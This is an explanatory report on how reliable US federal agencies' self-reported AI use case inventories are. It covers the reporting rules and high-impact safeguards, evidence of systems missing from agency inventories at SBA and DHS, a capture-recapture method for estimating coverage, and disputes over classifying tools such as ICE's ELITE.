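# How reliable is agency self-reporting as an AI oversight mechanism?

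## What US agencies must report about their AI

Each year, US federal agencies must compile a list called an AI use case inventory, send it to the White House budget office and publish most of it. Each use case is one specific purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use an AI system. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs lists a voice bot for its call centers and a tool that summarizes clinical data, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

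Agencies also report in the inventory which of their systems they judge to be risky and whether the safeguards for those systems are in place. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) says that most research and journalism on federal AI starts from the agencies' combined inventories, and warns that the data are self-reported.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the reporting rules and collects the inventories. Each agency's chief AI officer maintains its inventory, sets up the process for classifying risky systems, and can excuse a system from a safeguard. The same officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

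Two kinds of auditor are separate from this chain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies on behalf of Congress. In 2023 it compared the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with the federal guidance and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB. An inspector general works inside a single agency but is legally independent of its management. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of that agency's riskier AI uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

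### Where the duty comes from

In December 2020, President Trump issued Executive Order 13960, which created the duty for agencies to inventory their AI use cases. The order also established common principles for how agencies design, buy and use AI. It did not cover independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Congress wrote the inventory into law two years later through the Advancing American AI Act, which also covers the independent regulators. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates the law to December 2022, as part of that year's defense authorization act. A president cannot cancel a statute by executive order, so the duty to keep an inventory remained when President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025.

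OMB made risk a formal part of the inventory in 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024; memorandum M-24-10) required every agency to appoint a chief AI officer and identify the uses that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply safeguards to those uses or stop using the AI, though OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. For uses that did not have to be listed individually, such as those of the Defense Department, agencies had to publish yearly totals, including how many affected rights or safety and whether those uses complied with the safeguards.

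The current rules date from April 3, 2025. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, or M-25-21, replaced the earlier memorandum but kept much of its structure: the chief AI officers, their council, the governance boards in large agencies and the inventories. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* makes the same point in its title. Most of the changes are to the safeguards. Vought merged the rights and safety categories into one, called high-impact AI, and added an exemption for pilot programs. He dropped several duties that had applied to rights-impacting systems, including testing for disparities between demographic groups, notifying people of adverse decisions and letting them opt out. He also removed the extensions and the yearly totals for unlisted uses.

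### Who reports, and what an entry contains

The duty covers executive departments, government corporations and independent regulators. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, but the Defense Department, unlike the intelligence agencies, must still apply the safeguards to its high-impact AI. The memorandum does not apply at all to AI that forms part of a national security system, whichever agency runs it.

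OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to leave out basic and applied research. But they must list the work if it aims to produce an application for the agency's own use, if the AI already has a significant influence on decisions about individuals, or if there is an approved agreement to move it into operation. When in doubt, agencies are supposed to include a use case.

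The guidance also lets agencies report 20 common AI uses collectively, such as drafting documents, generating code and transcribing meetings. Any of these uses that is high-impact still needs its own entry.

All other use cases get individual entries, including those in development, in a pilot or retired since the previous inventory. The form has 23 general fields, though not every use case needs all of them. The agency gives each use case's name, the responsible office and the stage of development. It explains in its own words what problem the AI should solve, what benefits it expects and what the system produces. Other fields cover the vendor, the data used for training or evaluation, any personal information involved and any demographic variables in the model. The agency also indicates in a multiple-choice field whether the use case is high-impact.

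Agencies fill in nine more fields, all about safeguards, for each deployed use case they have marked as high-impact. Seven are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the system before deployment and whether affected people can appeal. In the other two, the agency describes the potential impacts and selects the steps it has taken to gather feedback. None of the nine requires the agency to provide the test results or the impact assessment itself. OMB's stated role in reviewing submissions is to work with agencies "in line with OMB's required data fields", so it checks how agencies complete the form more than it checks the AI system.

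OMB receives more information about agencies' AI use than the public does. Agencies had to submit their 2025 inventories to OMB by December 22, 2025 and post public versions by January 28, 2026. An agency may remove a use case from the public version if disclosing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy, such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. OMB does not allow an agency to withhold an entry merely because the public never encounters the system, or to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

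### High-impact AI and its safeguards

AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The full definition covers effects on civil rights and privacy; access to services such as housing, credit and employment; access to critical government resources; human health; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets, including sensitive government information. A system can qualify even if a human oversees the decision.

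Whether a system meets this definition depends largely on whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. A model that ranks benefit claims would meet the test if its ranking were the main reason for a refusal, but not if it were one minor input among many. Young had already used the phrase before M-25-21, telling agencies to ask whether the output was a principal basis for a decision.

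To leave less room for judgment, Vought lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, fraud detection in government services, and hiring. An agency can rebut the presumption if an "appropriate agency official" documents the reasons in writing and notifies the chief AI officer, who must give the document to OMB on request. Under the 2024 rules, the chief AI officer had to make that decision personally and report it to OMB within 30 days. In August 2026, the government's personnel office said that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

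Once an agency classifies a use as high-impact, it must follow seven minimum practices. It has to:

- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor performance and adverse effects;
- train the people who operate the system;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
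- give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment is the most demanding document of the set. It covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. An independent reviewer, meaning someone at the same agency who did not help develop the system, must examine the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.

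Vought gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. An agency whose high-impact AI system does not comply must safely stop using it, with two lawful exceptions.

A waiver is a written decision by the chief AI officer that a particular system need not follow one or more of the practices. The officer must base it on a risk assessment of that system and find that the practice would either increase overall risks to safety or rights or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver remains valid. The agency also publishes a summary. The current memorandum and its predecessor state the grounds for a waiver in the same words, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the current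 standard as broader and more permissive.

A new exemption lets agencies skip the minimum practices for a pilot program if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it and tracks it centrally. Agencies should still follow the practices where practicable, and people who interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible. Vought sets no maximum number of users or months, so each agency decides how large a pilot can grow before it counts as deployment.

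### How large the inventory is

The combined inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 use cases. Agencies classified 445 of them, or about 12%, as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. GovExec reports that 56 agencies made submissions, while Brookings reports that 41 documented use cases. The difference may be agencies that reported having no AI.

Reports of the growth since 2024 differ much more. GovExec put it at 105%, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* at nearly 70%. Both figures are arithmetically correct because OMB published more than one count for 2024. On December 17, 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) showed 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies. Five weeks later, the updated page, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), showed 2,133 from 41 agencies.

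Four late submissions account for the entire difference of 376 use cases: the Justice Department with 240, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. The delay had a proportionally larger effect on the risk figures. Justice had classified 124 of its uses as affecting rights or safety, and adding them raised the government-wide total of such uses from 227 to 351. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), the official summary by the federal chief information officer, had already used the smaller count, reporting more than 1,700 uses across 37 agencies.

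The later count is the better baseline, which makes the growth about 69%. That figure measures growth in reporting, which can happen without a matching rise in use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in actual use. NASA had begun to include research and development that it had previously left out. Without NASA in either year, the increase is about 51%.

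### Four claims in every inventory

An agency that publishes an inventory is making four separate claims:

1. The list is complete.
2. Each system on it is described correctly.
3. Each system is classified correctly.
4. The stated safeguards exist.

Suppose a fictional Farm Relief Agency lists a use case called Claim Screener. According to the entry, the system scores each farmer's crop-loss claim for likelihood of fraud. The agency has marked the system as deployed and high-impact, and has answered "yes" to the questions about testing and appeals.

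The whole entry is a self-report, that is, the agency's account of its own system. The "yes" about testing is also an attestation, meaning the agency states that it has met a requirement but supplies no evidence. Verification means checking a report against evidence that the reporter did not choose or produce. For example, an auditor could draw a sample of old claims, run them through Claim Screener and compare the scores with what investigators found. The auditor would learn more from a test summary written by the agency than from the "yes", but reading that summary alone would not be verification in this sense.

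The auditor would need different evidence for each of the agency's claims. The test on old claims would show how well Claim Screener detects fraud, but not whether farmers who appeal ever reach a human reviewer. To check the description, the auditor would have to watch the system in use, since it might freeze payments automatically as well as score claims. The classification depends on what caseworkers do with the scores, so records of how often they overrule them would be good evidence. The entry can't show whether the agency listed every system, so the auditor would have to search contracts, software licenses and staff accounts for any it left out.

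The agency had to answer the nine questions about safeguards only because it had first listed Claim Screener and then classified it as high-impact. If it had left the system off the list, there would be no entry to question. A high share of "yes" answers therefore describes only the systems that an agency has both listed and classified as high-impact.

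## Whether the inventories are complete

An agency can describe every listed system accurately and still leave out half of the systems it uses. Coverage, the share of reportable systems that an agency reports, has to be checked against sources outside the inventory, such as privacy documents, contract records, auditors' interviews, lawsuits or leaks. All of these have revealed missing systems, but none gives a coverage rate for the whole government.

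### How a system reaches the list

The chief AI officer at headquarters may never have heard of Claim Screener, the fictional system that the claims office uses every day to score farmers' claims for fraud. To find such systems, the officer's staff send each component of the agency a request for information, known as a data call. A contact person there passes it to the individual offices. A manager in the claims office decides whether Claim Screener is AI and, if so, fills in the form. The chief AI officer's staff then merge the answers, settle doubtful cases, send the list to OMB and publish whatever they don't withhold.

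Agencies vary a good deal in how they build their inventories. In 2023, FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that’s a problem* compared the methods of more than 20 large agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency, the General Services Administration and the Education Department ran data calls. The Labor Department found most of its entries through its own AI center and the rest by contacting business units. The Small Business Administration searched the information systems it tracks under federal security law. The method matters because a search of registered systems would probably miss a chatbot that staff open in a web browser.

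An inventory can miss an office's AI uses if no one there is responsible for reporting them. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, found that the Energy Department's 2022 inventory contained 45 use cases from just three offices, and that each office named one person as the contact for all its entries. Yet in 2020 the department's fossil energy office had advertised more than 60 AI-enabled projects. Some of those may have been research that the rules exempted, but Lawrence and colleagues thought it plausible that the other offices had never appointed anyone to answer. A reader of the inventory cannot tell an office that ignored the data call from one that has no AI.

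### When nobody asks

According to GAO's May 2026 audit, *AI in Small Business Contracting*, the Small Business Administration went years without publishing any AI use cases, for reasons that changed over time. From 2021 through 2023 the agency believed it had nothing to report, although it had adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs. Officials told GAO that they had missed the tool because they hadn't asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

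The agency gave a different explanation at the time. In May 2023 it posted a notice that it had checked its information systems and found no AI use cases, FedScoop reported. That same month it announced on its website that it was using AI to vet loan applications. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the first phase of the search had focused on how program offices used AI for their own internal efficiency. This seems to conflict with the later account, in which nobody had canvassed those offices.

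In 2024 the Small Business Administration (SBA) introduced a central form for reporting AI, which produced an internal list of 21 use cases by the end of the year. The agency said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December 2024, but it never did. Officials could not tell GAO why, and they did not know whether the agency had sent the list to OMB. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the decisions. The agency also changed chief information officers several times in early 2025, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

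The agency paused all its AI in March 2025 and published its first inventory with any entries on March 12, 2026, six weeks late. GAO found seven use cases in it, all pilots or earlier-stage projects that began in June 2025 or later. Agencies must also list recently retired systems, which seems to cover any of the 21 that the agency shut down during 2025. The agency accepted GAO's recommendation to write down who is responsible for the inventory and how to compile it, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

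The 2024 episode is in some ways more worrying than the earlier omissions. A better data call would have fixed those, but in 2024 the agency published nothing even though it had already found its systems.

### When managers don't know

A data call also fails if managers reply in good faith without knowing what their staff do. The clearest example predates the public inventories and comes from GAO's June 2021 audit of facial recognition in federal law enforcement. GAO found that 14 agencies used systems owned by others, such as state governments and private companies, in criminal investigations, and that 13 of them did not track which of these systems their employees used. Officials at one agency first told GAO that its employees used no outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one.

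The poll corrected that answer, but other wrong answers may have gone uncorrected. BuzzFeed News compared what agencies had told GAO with leaked usage data from Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against photographs collected from the web. It found signs of use at five agencies that had not reported using Clearview. The company had offered free trials to individual officers, who could run searches without a contract or a purchase order, so headquarters or an auditor searching procurement records might have missed these searches.

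The leaked data were not conclusive about the agencies themselves, because one officer's trial account shows that someone at the agency ran searches, but not that the agency had adopted the tool. It is debatable whether such searches count as an agency "use". Agency use is easier to establish once the agency controls access. By May 2024, a single unit at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) controlled the agency's Clearview licenses, according to a leaked document described in Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem*. Someone compiling an inventory could at least ask that unit.

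### When staff and agencies disagree about what AI is

Even a manager who knows what software the office uses may decide that it isn't AI. The 2020 executive order borrowed its definition of AI from a 2018 defense law. That definition covers systems that "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to datasets", but also any set of techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task. Read broadly, it could include much ordinary scoring software. Lawrence and colleagues found large differences in what agencies chose to include. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration supplied 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 use cases, all for scientific research, while many other parts of the department listed none.

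The order's exemptions left still more to judgment. It excluded AI embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors and map software. That is sensible for a spelling checker, but Lawrence and colleagues pointed out that ChatGPT is also a common commercial product, and an agency's reliance on it could matter a great deal. AI can also be missed when a vendor adds it to software an office has used for years, because the office buys nothing new and so nothing prompts the manager to report it.

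The order also excluded research and development but required agencies to list planned uses, and it is often unclear which of the two a project is. The Environmental Protection Agency left out several uses that it had discussed in a July 2022 presentation, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those uses were still in development. The later jump in NASA's entries came mostly from a change in which projects counted as research and development.

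Agencies have also removed entries after publishing them. The Transportation Department deleted an entry about air traffic staff using ChatGPT to help write code after FedScoop asked about it, and said it had listed the use in error. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), several entries from the immigration benefits agency disappeared in November 2023. *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports that DHS restored them without explanation after a researcher asked why they were gone. A December 2024 letter published by the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024) asked again for an explanation.

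*Automating Deportation* is a report by two advocacy groups, Just Futures Law and Mijente, which later sued the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for its AI records. Their evidence on definitions is still useful. In June 2024 they complained that the DHS inventory left out long-standing tools. They discussed the Hurricane Score, which ICE used to help decide how closely to monitor people released from detention. They called it only "seemingly" AI-powered, but DHS listed it in its next inventory.

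DHS has also removed systems from its inventory. Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis*, examined entries that the department had marked as retired. It had shut down some of these systems, but had removed others because it decided they were not AI. A reader who sees "retired" therefore can't tell whether the department switched the system off or just stopped calling it AI.

### When the agency withholds an entry

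Agencies also leave systems out on purpose, which the rules allow within limits. The Justice Department listed 315 entries for 2025 and acknowledged that the inventory was incomplete because of restrictions on sharing information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. That acknowledgment is helpful, but readers can't tell how much is missing now that OMB no longer requires yearly totals for unlisted uses.

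Sensitivity is a poor explanation for some of the best-known omissions, though. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses facial recognition in its Traveler Verification Service to match travelers entering and leaving the country. By 2022 CBP had published six privacy impact assessments about its biometric entry and exit program and a public website about the technology. Yet Lawrence and colleagues did not find the service in the DHS inventory. CBP had plainly not kept the service secret, so a failure in the reporting process is the likelier explanation.

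In 2023 FedScoop found that the Transportation Security Administration had similarly omitted its facial recognition program. The agency's only entry was an algorithm for assessing COVID-19 risk at airports. DHS has since disclosed more about its use of facial recognition. Its 2025 inventory includes several facial recognition services, three of them at ICE, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

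### Checking the inventories against known AI use

Lawrence, Cui and Ho carried out the broadest outside test, in October and November 2022. They first broke two executive orders and the AI in Government Act into 45 requirements and looked for public evidence that the government had met each one. Their headline figure is that they could verify fewer than 40%, but their detailed tally is lower, with 12 requirements met (27%), 7 not met and 26 unknown. Many of the 26 unknowns never required anyone to publish anything, so the tally is weak evidence that agencies ignored the requirements.

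The test of the inventories is more informative, because agencies were specifically required to publish them. The researchers started with an official directory of 278 federal agencies and sub-agencies. They removed the defense and intelligence bodies, the independent regulators and a few defunct organizations, which left 220. For each one, they checked the web address the government had recommended for inventories and the collection on AI.gov, then searched the web and the agency's own website. They counted a sub-agency as having an inventory if at least one of its use cases appeared in its parent department's list.

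| Group | Without an inventory, counting sub-agencies separately | Without an inventory, counting parent agencies only |
|---|---|---|
| All covered agencies | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| Agencies with more than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Agencies with AI use already documented | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The 76% figure sounds the worst, but it is the least informative because many of the 220 agencies are small and may have had no AI, and the guidance didn't specify whether an agency without AI had to publish a statement to that effect. The fairest test is the group of 49 agencies where an earlier study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, had already identified AI use in 2019. Having no AI to report is a much less likely explanation for a missing inventory at these agencies.

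Even this test is imperfect, because the 2019 study included agencies that had only considered using AI for a core function, and some projects could have ended by 2022. Lawrence and colleagues therefore rechecked the 23 parent agencies and found only two where current use was unclear, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission. For other reasons, the 47% is too low as a measure of missing systems. The earlier study counted only machine learning, a narrower category than the order's definition of AI, and agencies had three more years to adopt new tools. The most important reason is that an agency passed if it listed a single system, even if it had 50.

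The housing department published an inventory page but reported no AI on it, stating that it did not "currently have any relevant AI use cases". The 2019 study had identified a prototype chatbot there, and FedScoop found that the department had written in December 2020 about plans for an AI chatbot at the Federal Housing Administration. Lawrence and colleagues accepted the page as an inventory in the two larger groups but counted the department as non-compliant in the group with documented AI. The Internal Revenue Service is a more serious case. Its system for detecting refund fraud used machine learning, and federal watchdogs had already published reports on the system, but neither the agency nor its parent, the Treasury, had an inventory.

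These findings rest on public documents. An agency could have shared its inventory with other agencies without posting it, which would be a failure of public disclosure but not of internal reporting. The researchers also found that larger agencies under closer White House supervision did better. Of the 22 covered departments and agencies with a statutory chief financial officer, 17 had published an inventory or declared that they had no AI uses. After the researchers released their first results in December 2022, several others did the same, including Education, the Treasury and the General Services Administration.

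The 47% failure rate is from 2022 and would be wrong to quote as today's rate, because Congress has since written the duty into law and OMB now collects the lists on a common form. It is still relevant that agencies left out systems anyone could find with a web search.

### What the immigration agencies listed internally

An agency's internal records allow a closer comparison with its public inventory. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) describes records that Just Futures Law, Mijente and Pangea Legal Services obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. According to these records, ICE was operating about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. CBP had about 75 systems, 62 of them active. Its public list later grew to roughly 60, close to the internal count of active systems.

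The ICE comparison implies coverage of about 55%, but the figure of 23 may come from a list that DHS published almost a year after the internal count. The American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, also counted 23 ICE use cases in a version of the 2024 inventory that DHS released on April 30, 2025. An archived copy of DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) from January 2025 shows 27 for ICE. The earlier list, for 2023, had only 39 entries for all the immigration agencies together.

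If so, the public list in May 2024 was probably even less complete. Suppose the 2023 list was still current. Even if all 39 of its entries belonged to CBP, it would have omitted 23 of CBP's 62 active systems and every ICE tool.

DHS did not necessarily break the rules each time it omitted a system, because the 42 ICE tools may include some that were sensitive, experimental or no longer in use. The rules also changed between the two lists. DHS (2024) attributed its longer inventory that December to new OMB guidance requiring agencies to disclose more use cases. But the rules can't explain every omission, because GAO's 2023 audit had already found 66 use cases that the department left out.

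Mackler gives the totals but does not name all the tools. Just Futures Law's page about the lawsuit, *Reining in AI Surveillance*, describes the case but does not include the released records. A full list of names would show which ICE tools were missing and whether CBP's lists converged, since two lists of about 60 systems each can contain different ones.

The leaked document that mentions Clearview is a separate record, also from May 2024. Biometric Update reported that it lists 115 systems and services available to ICE's investigators. Comparing 115 with 23 would be a mistake, because many of the 115 are ordinary databases of court files, visas or vehicle registrations. Others clearly involve AI, such as Traffic Jam, which uses machine learning to analyze online sex advertisements. Someone would have to sort the document entry by entry before using it to check the inventory.

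A yearly inventory can also be accurate when it is published and then go out of date. According to FedScoop, the inventory DHS published in January 2026 included 25 ICE use cases that were not in its list from the previous summer. One was Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app for officers in the field, which journalists had reported on several months before it appeared in the inventory.

### Estimating how many systems are missing

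Comparing an inventory with a second list reveals systems missing from the inventory. With one further assumption, it also gives an estimate of how many systems are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release a first catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the Farm Relief Agency has 60 AI systems in its inventory. An auditor searches its contract records and finds 40 AI systems, of which 24 are also in the inventory. The inventory therefore contains 24 of the 40, or 60%. If it contains the same share of all the agency's systems, then its 60 entries are 60% of the total, and the agency has about 100 systems. In general:

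estimated total = (systems on list A × systems on list B) ÷ systems on both

Here the estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100 systems. The two lists together contain 76 different systems, so about 24 are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total between about 80 and 120, and coverage between about 50% and 75%.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a system in the contract records is no more and no less likely to appear in the inventory than any other system. Agencies' lists often won't be independent. Large, expensive systems tend to appear on both lists, since the chief information officer's staff know about them and they leave plenty of paperwork. Small tools that employees build or try out for themselves tend to appear on neither. Suppose the agency has 20 such tools in addition to the 100 systems. The auditor's lists and estimate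 stay the same, but the true total is 120 and the inventory covers 50% of it. When the same systems tend to appear on both lists, the method makes the inventory look more complete than it is.

The simple estimate can also understate coverage. Suppose 20 of the 60 inventory entries are tools that the agency built itself, that the inventory includes every such tool, and that none of them appears in the contract records. The auditor should then apply the formula only to purchased systems: 40 × 40 ÷ 24, or about 67. Adding the 20 built in-house gives about 87 systems and coverage of 69%, rather than 60%. Poor matching causes the same error. If the contract records use a vendor's product name and the inventory uses the agency's own name for the system, the auditor will miss some matches and overestimate the total.

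The first error seems more likely for federal inventories, at least when both lists come from headquarters. Free trials, browser tools and new features in old software are hard to find in contract records for much the same reasons that data calls miss them. An auditor would do better with a second list from a different source, such as network logs or interviews with frontline staff. If the two lists still seemed to favor the same systems, the auditor could treat the resulting coverage rate as an upper limit.

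The 2022 study in effect took the first step of this calculation for whole agencies, and found that 26 of the 49 with documented AI use (53%) had an inventory. That figure is probably biased upward in the same way, because the 2019 study found AI largely by searching the web, and an agency that advertises its AI online is probably more willing than most to publish an inventory.

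## How agencies decide which systems need safeguards

Once a system is on the list, the agency decides whether it is high-impact. If a high-impact system is in full use, the agency must follow the seven minimum practices, stop using the system if it falls short of them, and answer nine more questions on the inventory form. None of these duties apply if the agency decides that the system isn't high-impact.

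Relabeling a system as not high-impact is also easier than getting a waiver. The chief AI officer must personally approve a waiver and recertify it every year, and it exempts the system only from the practices it names. A less senior official can decide that a system is not high-impact, which exempts it from all seven practices and never needs renewal.

Agencies determine that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact far more often than they grant waivers. In April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* described a single waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had attached it to a system labeled not high-impact, which shouldn't need one. FedScoop also reported that the combined inventory for 2025 contained 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. That is about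 one for every four high-impact uses.

### From presumption to label

Claim Screener, the fictional fraud detector at the Farm Relief Agency, falls into one of the 15 categories that OMB presumes are high-impact. An agency official must decide whether its scores are a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect farmers. An official who decides they aren't writes down why and notifies the chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time. The agency then marks the system "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact".

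Officials may be able to skip the written explanation. Vought's list covers AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Under a literal reading, an official who thinks Claim Screener is not a principal basis could say that the presumption never applied, mark the system "not high-impact" and write nothing. The 110 documented exceptions could therefore undercount such judgments.

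Vought requires each agency to publish a summary and justification of every determination, or to state that it has none, and he promised detailed instructions from OMB. But OMB's 2025 reporting guidance has instructions only for publishing waivers, and its list of inventory fields has none for the reasons behind a label. It is also unclear whether OMB sees every determination. In the body of his memorandum, Vought tells chief AI officers to provide determinations on request, but in the closing table of deadlines he tells agencies to report them directly.

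Agencies use different processes to decide which AI systems need safeguards. According to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), the Energy Department has a working group with a checklist, Transportation has a review committee that advises its chief AI officer, and Labor uses an impact assessment form.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) described an unusually thorough process in 2024. *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024) explains that the senior AI official in each component made an initial judgment with lawyers and subject experts. The department's information, privacy and civil rights offices then reviewed it, and Hysen, as chief AI officer, made the final decision. He found that 39 uses affected rights or safety and that 27 others did not, even though they fell into categories presumed to do so. In January 2026, under the current rules, the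 figures for active uses were 51 and 46, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The exempted share rose from 41% to 47%, so the looser signing rules have not obviously changed the results at DHS very much.

Across the government, the share of uses in the riskier categories fell from about 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, partly because NASA newly listed hundreds of research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%.

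### What counts as a principal basis

Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* points out that "a principal basis" for a decision need only be an important factor, not the main one. Human oversight alone does not exempt a system, but Vought adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the result. Officials can cite the main text to include a system or the footnote to exempt it.

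Two of Hysen's decisions show how flexible the test is, because he reached opposite conclusions even though officers made the final decision in both cases. He ruled that Customs and Border Protection's surveillance towers did not affect rights, because the AI only distinguishes people from other objects and an agent reviews every alert. He still ordered the agency to apply the safeguards because of public interest, and said he would change his mind if the AI predicted who belonged to a smuggling group or if its alerts sent out agents automatically. But he ruled that the Hurricane Score did affect rights, because it was one of many factors that officers considered when supervising people released from immigration detention.

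The difference may be that the score assesses a particular person. Just Security rejected the reasoning about the towers, arguing that their whole purpose is to start a chain of events that ends with agents detaining people.

The label on the Hurricane Score triggered a review in which Hysen's staff found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was not testing the score enough for bias. They helped ICE compare scores with who had actually absconded, and reported that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. The rules would not have required that test if DHS had labeled the score differently.

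Kupor (2026), the director of the government's personnel office, gives the fullest official reading of the test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. He tells agencies to ask what actually serves as the justification for a decision. If an official reads the application and reaches an independent conclusion, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis. Kupor thinks this can hold even when AI scores and ranks the candidates, if the official can trace each score to the agency's rating plan and the applicant's own answers. If officials simply approve what the AI produces, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure. His office consulted OMB, but these are not OMB rulings.

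This standard is sensible, but an official can't apply it properly from a written procedure, because it depends on how carefully colleagues read the files when they are busy. Kupor's model form has the agency describe its review steps, and reconsider if an audit shows that they aren't working, but it has no space for how often reviewers disagree with the AI.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question would leave less room for argument but would bring many more systems under the safeguards.

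### The argument over ELITE

ELITE is a tool that ICE bought from the data analysis company Palantir and has used since June 2025. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ELITE's language models extract addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants. Officers review the resulting leads and share the ones they can act on. DHS presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then determined that it was not.

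The department argues that the AI only extracts and standardizes addresses, that officers check them, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. This argument has real support in the rules, because Vought applied the requirements only to the functions of a system that use or rely on AI. If a language model only copies an address from a warrant into a database, it is doing clerical work, and the software around it may not be AI.

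Critics consider how officers use the whole tool. 404 Media's *'ELITE'* reports that the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets, shows a dossier on each person and gives a confidence score for their current address. ICE uses it to find places where many people the agency might detain may be. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, finds it implausible that a tool for choosing which neighborhoods to raid has no significant effect on rights or safety.

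Officers' testimony about the tool also came up in a federal lawsuit in Oregon, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. In February 2026 the judge found that ICE had probably made unlawful warrantless arrests there, but the ruling was not about the software's label.

An ICE official said Palantir's technology raised the agency's success rate in locating targets from about 27% to nearly 80%, according to Latin Times, citing 404 Media. This increase doesn't resolve the argument, because the technology reportedly combines 30 to 40 datasets and address extraction may account for little of the gain.

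The critics' case seems stronger, though by less than the description of the map suggests. DHS justifies the label by saying ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", but elsewhere in the same entry it describes them as "enriched leads". A map that plots addresses extracted by AI arguably relies on AI. Human review is a weaker defense under Vought's rules, and ELITE would probably have counted as high-impact under Hysen's reasoning about the Hurricane Score.

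ICE could strengthen its case by counting how many of the addresses officers visited came only from the AI, and how many AI-extracted addresses officers rejected. Outsiders can't easily get these counts. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE* reports that Just Futures Law has sued for records about the tool. Palantir (2026) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that its contracts limit how specific it can be about its work.

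### The fraud detector the SBA did not list

In January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. That September, the agency's inspector general objected in Report 26-15 that the pilot was missing from the inventory and appeared to be high-impact. SBA managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, FedScoop reported.

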